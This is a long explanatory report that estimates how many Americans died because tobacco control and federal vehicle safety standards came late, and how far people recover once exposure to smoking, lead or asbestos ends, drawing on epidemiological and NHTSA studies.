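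The researchers first used national surveys to simulate the lives of Americans born between 1890 and 1970. They gave each simulated person an age of starting to smoke, a number of cigarettes a day, in some cases an age of quitting, and an age of death from causes other than lung cancer. For the history without tobacco control, they assumed that people would have quit as rarely as those born in 1900–1904, who lived most of their lives without knowing the risks.

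Six research groups then estimated lung cancer deaths from the same smoking histories, each with its own model. Five used a mathematical model of how cancer develops, in which smoke mainly makes cells that have already mutated multiply faster. The sixth combined regressions with a model of tumour growth. The groups also fitted their models to different data, including long-term studies of nurses and other health workers, a large American Cancer Society cohort and a cancer registry.

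The model from Yale University gives these numbers of lung cancer deaths at ages 30 to 84 between 1975 and 2000. The middle row shows the recorded deaths.

| History | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tobacco control | 2,670,897 | 1,273,151 | 3,944,048 |
| What happened | 2,067,775 | 1,051,978 | 3,119,753 |
| All smoking ends in 1965 | 958,862 | 438,858 | 1,397,720 |

Averaged over the six models, ending all smoking in 1965 would have prevented 2,504,042 lung cancer deaths compared with no tobacco control. The actual decline in smoking prevented 795,851 of them, or 32%. The other 1.7 million people died because Americans went on smoking after 1965. This estimate of the deaths caused by delay uses the strictest comparison, which is with immediate and complete action.

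The history without tobacco control is the most speculative, since nobody knows how much Americans would have smoked if they had never learned of the danger. It affects the estimate of deaths prevented but not the 1.7 million, which is the difference between the deaths that occurred and those that would have occurred if smoking had ended.

The six models' estimates of the toll range from 1.61 to 1.83 million. Such close agreement is reassuring about the biology but less so about the smoking histories, because all six groups used the same histories and an error in them would affect every estimate. The models built on cohort studies predicted fewer deaths among American men than occurred, probably because volunteers in such studies are not typical of the population. Four groups adjusted their models to match the recorded deaths, but the other two got similar totals without adjusting theirs,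 so the adjustment cannot explain the result.

The 1.7 million figure is also incomplete because the study stops in 2000, when the toll was still growing. Half of these deaths occurred in the last 10 of the 26 years, with about 90,000 in 2000 alone. The benefits of the decline in smoking have come late for the same reason. A newer National Cancer Institute study, described in Science News' *Cancer screening and quitting smoking have saved nearly 6 million lives*, found that the United States avoided about 3.45 million lung cancer deaths between 1975 and 2020, almost all of them because people smoked less. The American Cancer Society (2025) puts the figure at more than 3.8 million for 1970–2022. The methods differ from those of the 2012 study, but if the estimates are roughly comparable, more than three-quarters of the benefit since 1975 came after 2000.

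### Deaths that quitting in 1965 could not prevent

In the Yale model, about 1.4 million Americans would still have died of lung cancer between 1975 and 2000 if everyone had stopped smoking in 1965. Some of them would have developed the disease even if they had never smoked, because radon, asbestos and air pollution also cause lung cancer, and some cases have no known cause. The rest would have been former smokers already harmed by their smoking before 1965, and only their deaths are committed harm.

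Moolgavkar and colleagues do not separate the two groups, but a rough division is possible. The executive summary of *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, 2014) attributes 87% of American lung cancer deaths in 2005–2009 to smoking and second-hand smoke. If the same share applied to the 3.12 million deaths of 1975–2000, about 400,000 would have occurred even if no one had smoked. That leaves about 1 million deaths as committed harm.

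The toll of delay depends on the date from which it is counted. Smoking caused about 2.7 million of the lung cancer deaths in these years. Action in 1965 would have prevented 1.7 million of them. Action in 1954 or 1950 would also have prevented some of the remaining million, because people who had smoked for 15 years would have stopped then instead of going on to 25 or 30. The risk of lung cancer depends more on how long a person smokes than on how many cigarettes they smoke a day, so an earlier date could add many deaths to the toll, but no more than about a million for this period.

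Moolgavkar and colleagues note that both figures could be wrong, because their models predict more lung cancer after the end of smoking than studies of people who never smoked would suggest. If the models overestimate these cancers, fewer than 1.4 million people would have died had smoking ended, and the delay caused more than 1.7 million deaths. The researchers doubt that the error is large, because the volunteers in those studies may have been unusually healthy and the models describe the risks of former smokers well.

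Past smoking has also made much of the future toll unavoidable. Warner and Mendez (2020), in *How much of the future mortality toll of smoking can be avoided?*, projected that Americans would lose 305 million years of life to smoking between 2018 and 2100. If every smoker had quit at the end of 2017, past smoking would still have taken 192 million of those years. Even a perfect policy could therefore have prevented only 37% of the expected loss.

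### From lung cancer to all causes

Most smoking deaths come from causes other than lung cancer, including heart disease, strokes, chronic lung disease and other cancers. Holford and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths*, extended the comparison to all smoking deaths. They combined Americans' smoking histories with death rates for smokers and non-smokers, and estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million people between 1964 and 2012. They estimated that it would have killed about 8.0 million more without tobacco control (plausible range 7.4 to 8.3 million). Each person saved gained nearly 20 years of life on average.

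The Surgeon General's total is higher, at 20.83 million deaths between 1965 and 2014. Most of the gap comes from people who did not die of their own smoking. The Department of Health and Human Services counts 2.46 million non-smokers who died of heart disease or lung cancer from other people's smoke, 108,000 deaths from conditions related to pregnancy and birth, and 86,000 deaths in house fires. Without these, the total is 18.18 million. The added deaths from 2013 and 2014 more than account for the remaining gap of about half a million. Kenneth Warner, who worked on both the Warner and Holford studies, said in an interview excerpted in The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014) that including second-hand smoke and those two years would also raise the estimate of deaths prevented from 8 million to about 10 million.

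Both totals may be somewhat low for smokers themselves. 2 Minute Medicine, a service that summarises medical research, notes that Holford and colleagues used older estimates of relative risk, which understate the danger to current smokers. Although the number of smokers has fallen since 1964, the Department of Health and Human Services finds that smokers today have a much higher risk of lung cancer than smokers did then, even though they smoke fewer cigarettes.

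Both totals count all deaths attributable to smoking, including those of people whose lungs and arteries were already damaged in 1964, so they are larger than the number of deaths caused by delay. In the lung cancer figures, about 63% of the deaths due to smoking would not have happened if smoking had ended in 1965. If that share held for every disease, delay would account for about 11 million of the 17.7 million deaths among smokers. This is only a rough estimate, because the share would differ for other diseases and periods. The risk of heart disease falls faster after quitting than the risk of lung cancer, which would raise the share, but the 17.7 million also includes the first ten years, when many of the deaths could no longer be prevented.

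The U.S. Surgeon General's *Eliminating Tobacco-Related Disease and Death* (2024) estimates that smoking still kills more than 490,000 Americans a year, including over 19,000 who die from second-hand smoke. Worldwide, smoking caused more than 175 million deaths between 1990 and 2021, or about 5.5 million a year. An editorial, *Smoking Cessation, or How to Avert Half a Billion Premature Deaths* (2024), estimates that smoking will kill 550 to 770 million of the 1.1 billion people who smoke now. That range assumes that few of them quit in time, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast. The use of leaded petrol in cars ended in 2021, but cigarettes have no end date, so every total given here will have to be revised upwards.

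### What a government could have done

Moolgavkar and colleagues chose an end to all smoking in 1965 as their comparison because it is simple and unambiguous, and they call it the best imaginable outcome. Nobody could have achieved it, because about 42% of American adults smoked, most of them were addicted, and the tobacco companies were rich and well connected. To criticise the governments of the time using the 1.7 million or the 11 million is therefore to hold them to an impossible standard.

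A fairer comparison keeps the decline in smoking as it was and changes only its date. Suppose that an official report like the one of 1964 had appeared in 1954, when the first cohort results came out, and that everything afterwards had happened ten years earlier. Holford's figures allow a rough estimate. Tobacco control prevented 11% of the smoking deaths that would otherwise have occurred in the first decade after the report, and 48% in 2004–2012, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*. The share therefore rose by nearly one percentage point a year, and starting ten years earlier would have raised it by about 9.5 points throughout. Without tobacco control there would have been 25.7 million deaths between 1964 and 2012 (17.7 million plus 8.0 million), so the earlier start would have prevented another

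25.7 million × 0.095 ≈ 2.4 million

deaths, or about 240,000 for each year of delay. That is less than a quarter of the toll with an instant end to smoking, but it is still more than the number of Americans who have died in all of the country's wars.

The estimate assumes that Americans in the 1950s would have responded to an official report as they did in the 1960s. They might have, since smokers cut down in 1953–1954 after only newspaper reports of the early studies. But doctors had shown little interest in those studies, and even after 1964 consumption did not begin to fall steadily until the early 1970s. If a report in 1954 had brought the decline forward by only five years, it would have prevented about 1.2 million deaths in the same period.

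Comparing groups of Americans is another way to check how many deaths could have been avoided. *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* (Tang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) covers white Americans aged 30 to 79. Among those who had studied beyond high school, death rates fell between 1992 and 2019. The paper estimates that 3.2 million fewer people with less education would have died if their death rates, which started higher, had fallen at the same pace. Smoking accounted for 63% of these deaths, or about 2 million, and opioids for 3%.

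This comparison requires only a rate of progress that millions of Americans achieved. It probably overstates what better policy could have done for the least educated group, people who did not finish high school, because that group shrank by more than two-thirds and those left in it may be poorer and sicker than its members were in 1992. But 1.9 million of the 3.2 million deaths were among people with exactly 12 years of education, a group whose size changed much less.

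Delaying even a single measure can lead to many deaths. *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings* projects that the ten-year delay in putting picture warnings on American cigarette packs will lead to 179,000 deaths by 2100. The estimate ranges from 90,000 to 266,000, depending on how many people quit or never start smoking because of the pictures.

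### Did smokers choose the risk?

Some people would leave most of these deaths out of the toll, because smokers chose to smoke. If adults know the danger and enjoy cigarettes enough to accept it, their deaths are arguably not losses that the government should have prevented. A count of deaths also omits the pleasure some people get from smoking, which is a real benefit to them.

The objection does not apply to everyone who died. Nearly 2.6 million of the 20.83 million deaths the Surgeon General counted, or about 12%, were of people who had not chosen to smoke. They were non-smokers killed by other people's smoke, or they died from conditions related to pregnancy and birth.

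It is also weak for the smokers who died in the twentieth century. Moolgavkar and colleagues note that changes in how many people took up smoking after the mid-1950s could have affected only those aged 55 or younger in 2000, and lung cancer is uncommon before that age. Most of the smokers who died of lung cancer between 1975 and 2000 must therefore have started before the official report of 1964, and many of them before there was any good evidence that smoking was harmful.

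Many smokers did quit, but nicotine makes quitting hard, and most people start too young to judge how hard it will be. Each day in 2014, more than 3,200 Americans under 18 smoked their first cigarette, while most adult smokers wanted to stop. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues wrote that the evidence against smoking would have been considered beyond dispute if it had concerned a new product, without hundreds of millions of addicted users and a large industry behind it.

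The tobacco industry tried to keep smokers from making an informed choice by casting doubt on the evidence. In December 1953 the heads of the main American tobacco companies met and, with the advertising firm Hill & Knowlton, agreed on a common strategy. They set up a research organisation, published a nationwide statement professing concern for public health, and hired a respected scientist who questioned the evidence. Alberg and colleagues report that the companies' own records show they knew the evidence was sound. The campaign began at about the time the cohort studies settled the question, and the companies were still paying critics to dispute the findings 20 years after the Surgeon General's report.

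The objection is stronger for people who started smoking in recent decades, when every pack carried a warning. Even for them, choice is not the whole explanation. In 2024 the share of smokers among the least educated white women was 37 percentage points higher than among the most educated, up from 21 points in 1990. The two groups' taste for cigarettes is unlikely to have diverged that much on its own.

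Respect for choice is no argument against telling people sooner that smoking was dangerous. An official report in 1954 would have banned nothing and left smokers freer to decide, because they would have known the risks. The estimate of 2.4 million deaths includes the effects of the taxes and smoking bans that followed the real report, so someone who objects to those measures should count fewer deaths. Nobody has worked out how many of the deaths information alone would have prevented.

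## Road deaths before vehicle safety standards

In 1965, motorists could not buy an American car whose steering column would collapse in a crash instead of crushing the driver's chest. Smokers could quit, but even careful drivers depended mostly on the manufacturer's choices to survive a collision. Because crashes kill at once, the danger of driving was clear without decades of follow-up. It took longer to recognize that people could survive many crashes in better cars, and then to get those cars onto the road.

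### What was known by 1966

In 1952 the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo set up a centre to study how crashes injure people. Its researchers found that stronger door locks, energy-absorbing steering wheels, padded dashboards and seat belts could prevent a large share of injuries. In 1956 the insurer Liberty Mutual paid for a demonstration car based on their findings, and Ford and Chrysler began offering lap belts as an option.

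*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, describes how carmakers and states then adopted seat belts. The American Medical Association and the National Safety Council were among those recommending belts. Volvo made the modern three-point belt, which crosses the chest as well as the lap, standard in Sweden in 1959. Wisconsin required lap belts in the front seats of new cars from 1961, and about half the states had similar laws by 1964. American manufacturers were fitting front lap belts to all new cars by 1964 or 1965.

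A government that required seat belts in 1960 would have been right to do so, but would have expected too large a benefit because early studies exaggerated it. Those studies compared belted and unbelted people in crashes and found that belts reduced deaths or serious injuries by 35% to 78%. But people who wore belts also drove more carefully and had milder crashes, and some uninjured people may have falsely claimed to have been wearing one. Kahane estimates that a lap belt in the front seat of a car lowers the risk of death by 27%.

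The steering column was a more obvious hazard. In older cars it was a rigid pole fixed to the front of the vehicle, and a frontal crash drove it back towards the driver. It was the leading cause of fatal and serious injuries to drivers in these crashes. Its replacement was a set of tubes that slide into one another and absorb the force of the driver's body. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors put the new column in all their North American cars for the 1967 model year.

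In September 1966, President Johnson signed the law that gave the federal government power over vehicle design, and the first standards took effect on 1 January 1968. They came 12 years after the demonstration car of 1956, a much shorter lag than for lead or tobacco. Yet about 270,000 people died in American cars and light trucks between 1960 and 1967 alone. Annual deaths rose from 28,183 to 39,327 over those years, and deaths per mile driven also rose until the middle of the decade, as the large generation born after the war began to drive.

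### Counting people who did not die

Estimating how many of those people better cars could have saved requires knowing how much each device reduces the risk of death. Comparing belted and unbelted people directly repeats the mistake of the early studies. NHTSA therefore uses double-pair comparison, a method based on cars carrying a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died. Both were in the same crash, so whether the passenger died shows how severe it was.

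In crashes between 1977 and 1985 where neither wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.983. Where only the driver wore a three-point belt, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.489. The belt therefore reduced the driver's risk by

1 − (0.489 / 0.983) ≈ 50%

Combining this with the other possible pairings, and including passengers, gives 48%. NHTSA uses 45% for cars.

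Kahane then works backwards from recorded deaths. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions with other vehicles, in cars that had air bags and collapsible columns. Air bags reduce the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3%, so without them there would have been 381 / (1 − 0.253), or 510 deaths. Belts reduce the risk by 42%, so without belts as well there would have been 510 / (1 − 0.42), or 879. Collapsible columns reduce it by 12.1%, so with rigid columns instead there would have been 879 / (1 − 0.121), or 1,000. The three devices together saved 619 drivers. Removing them in a different order would change the number of lives attributed to each, but not the total.

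Repeating this for every type of crash and device gives 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, with the yearly figure rising from 115 to 27,621. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the total, steering columns for 79,989 and frontal air bags for 42,856. Occupants of the average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56% lower risk of death than they would have had in a late-1950s vehicle with the same driver on the same roads.

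Nobody can identify the people who were saved, and Kahane concedes in a shorter paper with the same title that the method takes "a leap of faith" on this point. The method also holds everything else constant. Without safer vehicles, yearly deaths in the model climb to 61,000, and Kahane accepts that the public might then have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

NHTSA also has an interest in finding that its own standards work, but its evaluations include unfavorable results. It found that head restraints had no detectable effect on deaths, and that plastic-lined windshields, which several manufacturers tried in the 1980s, did not reduce bleeding injuries. The model counts only devices with a statistically significant effect on deaths.

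Safer vehicles were only part of the reason road deaths fell. Deaths per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, and Kahane estimates that they would have fallen by 57% without any of the safety devices. Much of the progress from other causes came between 1966 and 1977, when new motorways opened, more people lived in cities, and the post-war generation grew out of its most dangerous driving years. The 1966 law was therefore not responsible for most of the improvement in the following decade, since the devices were preventing only about 10% of potential deaths by 1977.

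### Credit and cost

*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a newer NHTSA report on the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), extends the count to 2019 and puts the number of lives saved since 1968 at more than 860,000. It attributes 64% of these (552,174) to the standards, down from 89% in the 2015 report, which attributed 547,938 lives saved to required equipment and 65,563 to voluntary equipment.

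The 2015 report and the newer one give similar figures for lives saved in 2012 (27,621 and 27,877), but the share credited to voluntary improvements rises from 8% in the first to 32% in the second. The 2015 report credited a standard with every life saved by complying equipment in vehicles built after the standard took effect, even if manufacturers had already been fitting it. The newer report's lower share for the standards is therefore a better guide to what they achieved. Even so, "voluntary" overstates how freely manufacturers fitted belts that many states already required, or steering columns they introduced when a federal rule was on its way.

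Simons and colleagues estimate that the equipment cost $1.05 trillion between 1968 and 2019, in 2019 prices, including the extra fuel that heavier vehicles burn. They value the benefits at $17.3 trillion, most of which is the value placed on life and health. They count each death prevented in 2019 as worth $11.3 million, including $9.7 million for the victim's lost quality of life. Counting only economic losses, such as earnings, medical care and damaged property, reduces the benefits to $3.7 trillion, three and a half times the cost.

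These sums do not include the cost of campaigns to persuade people to wear belts. In 2019 the benefits were 23 times the cost, compared with about 16 times for the whole period, so the average must overstate the ratio for some earlier years. Equipment became cheaper as manufacturers learned to make it, and belts saved more people once more people wore them.

### From lives saved to a toll of delay

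The same figures can give a rough idea of how many people died because of the delay. The calculations below are illustrations, not published estimates, and cover only people inside cars and light trucks. Kahane reconstructed the death counts for the 1960s by scaling National Safety Council figures, because the federal database begins in 1975.

The simplest calculation applies the 56% reduction to everyone who died from 1960 to 1967:

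270,056 × 0.56 ≈ 151,000 deaths

This is an upper bound, and no government could have come near it. It assumes that cars had air bags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, decades before manufacturers sold them. It also assumes that 86% of people wore seat belts, as they did in 2012.

Lap belts existed, and if every occupant had worn one, deaths would have fallen by 27%, or about 73,000. But most Americans did not wear belts even when they had them. The earliest national surveys found that 19% of drivers wore belts in 1976 and only 11% in 1979–1982. If 15% of occupants had worn lap belts in the 1960s, deaths would have fallen by about 4% (0.15 × 27%), or 11,000.

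Even that is probably too high, because the people who chose to wear belts were the least likely to have a serious crash. In Kahane's model, belts saved 546 people in 1973, when most cars had them, or 1.3% of those who would otherwise have died. The same share for 1960–1967 would be about 3,600 people, and belts had already saved about 1,200 in those years.

NHTSA estimated that fitting energy-absorbing steering columns to every car would save 1,300 people a year at 1978 levels of traffic, equal to 3.7% of the 34,988 occupants who died that year. Applying the same percentage to occupant deaths in the 1960s gives about 10,000 deaths that the columns could have prevented over the decade.

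| Assumption for 1960–1967 | Reduction in deaths | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and belt use of 2012 | 56% | 151,000 |
| Lap belts, worn by everyone | 27% | 73,000 |
| Lap belts, worn by 15% | 4% | 11,000 |
| Lap belts, as effective overall as belts in 1973 | 1.3% | 3,600 |
| Collapsible steering columns in every vehicle | 3.7% | 10,000 |

Collapsible steering columns and realistic seat belt use would therefore have prevented between 12,000 and 20,000 deaths, or about a tenth of the upper bound. The lower end is more believable. Collapsible columns first went on sale in the 1967 models, so even this figure assumes manufacturers could have developed them several years sooner.

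### Old cars and unworn belts

Those estimates also assume that every vehicle on the road had the equipment. But a standard applies only to new vehicles, so older ones delay its benefit, much as latency delays the benefit of a ban. The first federal standards took about 6 years to reach most vehicles in use, and recent ones take about 12 because vehicles now last longer. In 2012 every new car had electronic stability control, but only 20% of the cars on the road did.

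A fairer estimate accounts for this by shifting the whole history earlier, as with smoking. Suppose the standards had arrived in 1960 instead of 1968, and vehicles had improved as slowly as they really did. Safety equipment would then have prevented 8.72% of potential deaths in 1967, the share actually reached in 1975, instead of 1.25%. The difference is 7.47% of that year's 39,826 potential deaths, or about 3,000 people.

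The delay led to an estimated 31,000 deaths from 1960 to 1975, or 3,900 for each year of delay. Of these, 12,400 came before 1968. The other 19,000 came after the standards took effect, because vehicles on the road were still less safe than they would have been if the standards had started earlier. The total leaves out some later deaths because estimates for years after 1975 would include the effect of the 1980s seat belt laws.

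The toll is far smaller than a similar estimate for smoking, 240,000 deaths a year, and it leaves out injuries. From the 1966 model year, American cars had a windshield that bulged instead of tearing when a head struck it. This reduced the more serious facial cuts from windshields by 74%, and NHTSA estimated that it would prevent 39,000 such cuts a year once every car had one. The new windshield had little effect on deaths, so the count of lives saved does not reflect this benefit.

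A second delay, in getting people to wear belts, may have led to more deaths than the first. From the 1974 model year, nearly all new cars had three-point belts in front, and a federal rule required manufacturers to keep the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. NHTSA dropped the rule after little more than a year. Belt use stayed below 20% until states began to require it, starting with New York in December 1984. By 1987, 29 states had such laws and 42% of drivers wore belts. The share of potential deaths that safety equipment prevented rose from 14% in 1984 to 25% in 1988, mostly because people began wearing the belts their cars already had.

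If belt laws had raised that share by 10 percentage points throughout 1975–1984, they would have prevented a tenth of about 365,000 potential deaths, or 36,000. The true number would be somewhat lower, because many older cars still had only lap belts. Such laws were also unlikely to pass in 1975, so soon after the engine rule had failed. But a belt law, unlike a new steering column, can prevent deaths in cars already on the road.

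### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that regulation had not reduced road deaths. In his account, drivers who feel safer drive faster or less carefully, so they have more crashes and kill more pedestrians, which cancels out the protection. If he was right, Kahane's method overcounts the lives saved, because it assumes that every crash would have happened anyway. Estimates of the deaths caused by delay would be too high for the same reason.

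Peltzman's data ended in 1972, which was too early for a good test. He was responding to engineering studies which implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment. Kahane later estimated that all safety equipment prevented only about 5% of potential deaths in 1972, so Peltzman was right that the claims of the time were too high. But an effect of 5% is easy to miss in national statistics, which can change by much more than that in a year. Occupant deaths fell by a fifth between 1973 and 1974, during an energy crisis.

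Belt laws offer a better test of whether belts make drivers more reckless, because they changed behaviour quickly and at different times in different places. By 1984 NHTSA had compared 11 countries and Canadian provinces that made belts compulsory. The fall in deaths there implied that belts were 47% effective when worn, almost exactly the figure researchers later found using double-pair comparison within individual cars. If belted drivers had become much more reckless, deaths would have fallen less.

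In a 2003 study of American belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belt use reduced total road deaths, but by significantly less than NHTSA's figures implied. They found no significant evidence that wearing belts made people drive less carefully. One possible reason for the gap is that the drivers most likely to crash are the last to obey a belt law.

Drivers may still offset some of the benefit of safer cars by taking more risks. Kahane's figures show that without safety equipment, deaths per mile would have stayed roughly flat from 1983 to 2007, even though drunk driving declined and roads and emergency care improved. Kahane suggests that more elderly drivers, more light trucks prone to rolling over, and busier, more prosperous lives cancelled out those gains, but more risk-taking would also fit the figures.

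But the offset would have to be very large to overturn the case for the standards. By Simons and colleagues' totals, the economic savings alone would cover the costs unless drivers undid more than 72% of the benefits. If the value of life and health is included, that threshold rises to 94%. Even then, drivers would gain something from the quicker journeys they chose. Neither the belt-law studies nor the crash data suggest an offset near that size.

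### Road deaths today

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, about 5% fewer than in 2010. Around nine in ten died in low- and middle-income countries. In 2015 the WHO found that vehicles sold in 80% of countries did not meet basic safety standards, so much of the world still lacked protection that American buyers had had for decades.

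Exporting those standards would help, but would not repeat the American result everywhere. More than half of the people killed on roads worldwide are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Of the 613,501 people in Kahane's count, only 2,936 were outside a car or light truck. Seat belts and safer steering columns don't protect people hit by cars, so countries where most victims are on foot or on two wheels also need lower speeds and safer streets. Poorer countries also tend to keep cars longer, so a standard adopted today will take longer to reach most of their traffic than the American standards of 1968 did.

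## What stopping a harm gives back, and what it does not

Bans, health warnings and safer designs can reduce the number of people harmed each year, but people already harmed may not regain their health or abilities. A collapsible steering column, for example, protects drivers in later crashes but does not help a driver whose chest was already crushed by a rigid one. The surroundings may also stay contaminated long after pollution stops.

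A loss is recoverable if some realistic later action can restore what was lost to the person or society that suffered it, and irreversible otherwise. Whether a loss is recoverable therefore depends on who suffered it and how long they can wait. If polluted soil will be clean in three centuries, the loss is recoverable for the city but not for anyone who lives there now.

### The rate of new harm

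Once exposure falls, new harm usually falls too. The average blood lead level of young American children dropped by almost 90% in the 30 years after 1976. Seat belts saved lives as soon as people wore them. Asbestos restrictions take much longer to show results, but 30 years after Sweden introduced them, men who had started work after the restrictions began had a lower risk of mesothelioma in the lining of the chest.

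This recovery is not guaranteed, because people can still be exposed to the same substance from other sources. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed lead from petrol worldwide in 2025, also report that blood lead levels have stopped falling or begun to rise again in many low- and middle-income countries. Leaded petrol released a little over 9 million tonnes of lead in about a century. Industry now produces about 16 million tonnes of lead a year, and 85% of it goes into batteries. Most of that lead stays inside the batteries, but if only 1% escaped during manufacture and recycling, more lead would be released each year than petrol released in an average year. Lead paint is also still legal in about half of the world's countries.

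### What former smokers regain

People already harmed recover much less evenly. The best evidence comes from smokers, because many quit at different ages and researchers could compare how long they lived.

In 1951 the epidemiologist Richard Doll and a colleague began surveying British doctors about smoking. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports the results for 34,439 male doctors after 50 years. Among those born between 1900 and 1930, men who kept smoking cigarettes died about 10 years earlier on average than men who had never smoked. Stopping at 30 gained about 10 years of life, stopping at 40 about 9, at 50 about 6 and at 60 about 3.

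These gains are relative to men who went on smoking. A man who stopped at 60 still lost about seven years of life compared with one who never started. Part of his gain came from avoiding further damage rather than from his body repairing damage already done.

People who quit recently provide better evidence of repair, since they have smoked for almost as long as those who continue. Cho, Brill and colleagues (2024), in *Smoking Cessation and Short- and Longer-Term Mortality*, combined records of 1.48 million adults in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada. Among people in their fifties who had quit less than three years earlier, the excess risk of death was 63% lower for women and 54% lower for men than for those who kept smoking. Three years of avoided damage probably cannot explain such a large difference. For people under 40, the reductions were 95% for women and 90% for men.

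Older people gain less from quitting smoking. Le, Mendez and Warner calculated the benefit of quitting at five ages for people who had smoked throughout adulthood, and Elsevier's *Attention Seniors! It's Never Too Late to Stop Smoking* (2024) gives their results. The last column divides the years saved by the years at stake.

| Age | Years of life lost by smoking on | Years saved by quitting | Share saved |
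|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 88% |
| 45 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 67% |
| 55 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 47% |
| 65 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 29% |
| 75 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 16% |

The gains are smaller than those of the British doctors at similar ages, but they shrink with age in the same way. Individuals also differ widely from the averages. Cho and colleagues estimate that smokers who die from smoking lose 24 to 26 years of life, while the others lose none. According to Le, Mendez and Warner, only 23% of people who quit at 65 gain a year or more, but nearly 10% gain at least eight years.

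Even people who quit smoking early don't always recover completely. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* puts the remaining excess risk of death at about 20% for people who smoke until 40. About one in six of those who die before 80 would have lived longer with a non-smoker's death rate. *Association between cigarette smoking status, intensity, and cessation duration with long-term incidence* found that the risk of a heart attack was still 9% higher 21 to 30 years after quitting. The lungs recover less well than the heart. In ScienceAlert's *Scientists reveal what happens to your life expectancy when you quit smoking*, Cho's team attributes this to irreversible damage to the airways.

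None of these studies randomly assigned people to quit, so quitters may have been healthier in other ways. In the doctors' study, though, men who stopped and men who continued had similar weight and blood pressure. Some men quit because they were already ill, which makes quitting look less useful than it is. The estimated benefit of stopping late in life may therefore be somewhat low.

### Treating children for lead

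Doctors hoped that removing lead from children's blood would help the children as quitting helps smokers. Succimer, a drug taken by mouth, binds to lead so that the body can excrete it, a treatment called chelation. American regulators approved succimer in 1991 for children with at least 45 µg/dL of lead in their blood, but nobody knew whether it would protect the intelligence of children with lower levels.

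Rogan, Dietrich and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children*, tested this in a trial of 780 children aged 12 to 33 months with blood lead levels of 20 to 44 µg/dL. Most came from poor families in run-down city housing. The researchers randomly assigned 396 children to receive up to three 26-day courses of succimer and 384 to receive identical placebo capsules. The psychologists who later tested the children did not know who had received which. The researchers also cleaned nearly all of the children's homes so that new dust would not undo the treatment.

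The children's blood lead averaged 26 µg/dL at the start. After a week of treatment, it was 11 µg/dL lower in the succimer group than in the other group. Blood lead in the succimer group then rose again, presumably because lead stored in the bones moved back into the blood. The difference between the groups averaged 4.5 µg/dL over the first six months and had largely disappeared after a year.

Three years after treatment began, both groups had an average IQ of 80.6. After adjustment for small differences between the groups, the children treated with succimer scored 1.1 points lower, with a confidence interval from 2.6 points lower to 0.5 higher. Researchers tested 647 of the children again at age seven, and *Effect of chelation therapy on the neuropsychological and behavioral development* (2004) reports that succimer had still not improved their thinking, behaviour or movement.

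This is strong evidence against giving succimer to such children, especially as the treated group also grew slightly less, but weaker evidence that lost intelligence can never return. Rogan and colleagues cite an estimate that a rise from 10 to 20 µg/dL lowers IQ by 2 to 3 points. On that scale, a lasting difference of 4.5 µg/dL would mean a gain of about one point, and the difference in the trial lasted only months. The curve that Sell and colleagues fitted is flatter at high levels and implies a gain of only about half a point, which the trial could not rule out.

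Later work on the same children suggests that lead exposure after the age of two also matters. In *IQ and Blood Lead from 2 to 7 Years of Age*, Chen, Dietrich and colleagues (2005) found that blood lead at seven predicted IQ at seven better than blood lead at two did. Children whose blood lead was in the upper half of the group at two but in the lower half at seven scored no worse than those in the lower half both times. Reducing exposure in older children therefore seems worthwhile. But every child in the trial had at least 20 µg/dL at the start, so even the lower half had a lot of lead at two, and the comparison cannot show that any of them recovered fully.

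Animal experiments give more direct evidence that some of the damage is reversible. *Succimer Chelation Improves Learning, Attention, and Arousal Regulation in Lead-Exposed Rats* (Stangle, Smith and colleagues, 2006) found that the drug improved the performance of young rats that had received lead, but caused lasting cognitive impairment in rats that had not received lead. *Another Look at Succimer* (Washam, 2007) describes the result as contradicting the children's trial. The result suggests that the brain can recover to some extent, but doctors still have no treatment that produces this recovery in children with moderate lead levels.

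No known treatment restores the IQ points that adults lost by growing up with leaded petrol. Some effects of the lead may still be emerging. *Historical Atmospheric Lead Concentrations (1960‐1974) and Memory Problems Half a Century Later* (Brown, Lombard and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans over 65 by how much lead the air in their area had contained in 1960–1974. Those in areas above the lowest level had about 20% higher odds of reporting memory problems.

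That finding needs confirmation. In the larger of the two surveys, people in the most polluted areas had no higher odds than people in moderately polluted ones, even though more lead should do more harm. Areas with cleaner air may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers knew where people lived in old age but not how much lead each person had absorbed.

### Asbestos disease after the bans

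Many asbestos victims did not know they had been harmed until long after their exposure ended. A British surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 because, as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973, he had breathed blue asbestos from damaged pipe insulation in tunnels under the London hospital where he worked. His family won £1.15 million in compensation in May 2000, just after Britain's ban took effect. A ban could have saved him only if it had come before his exposure began in 1966, almost 70 years after Lucy Deane's warning of 1898.

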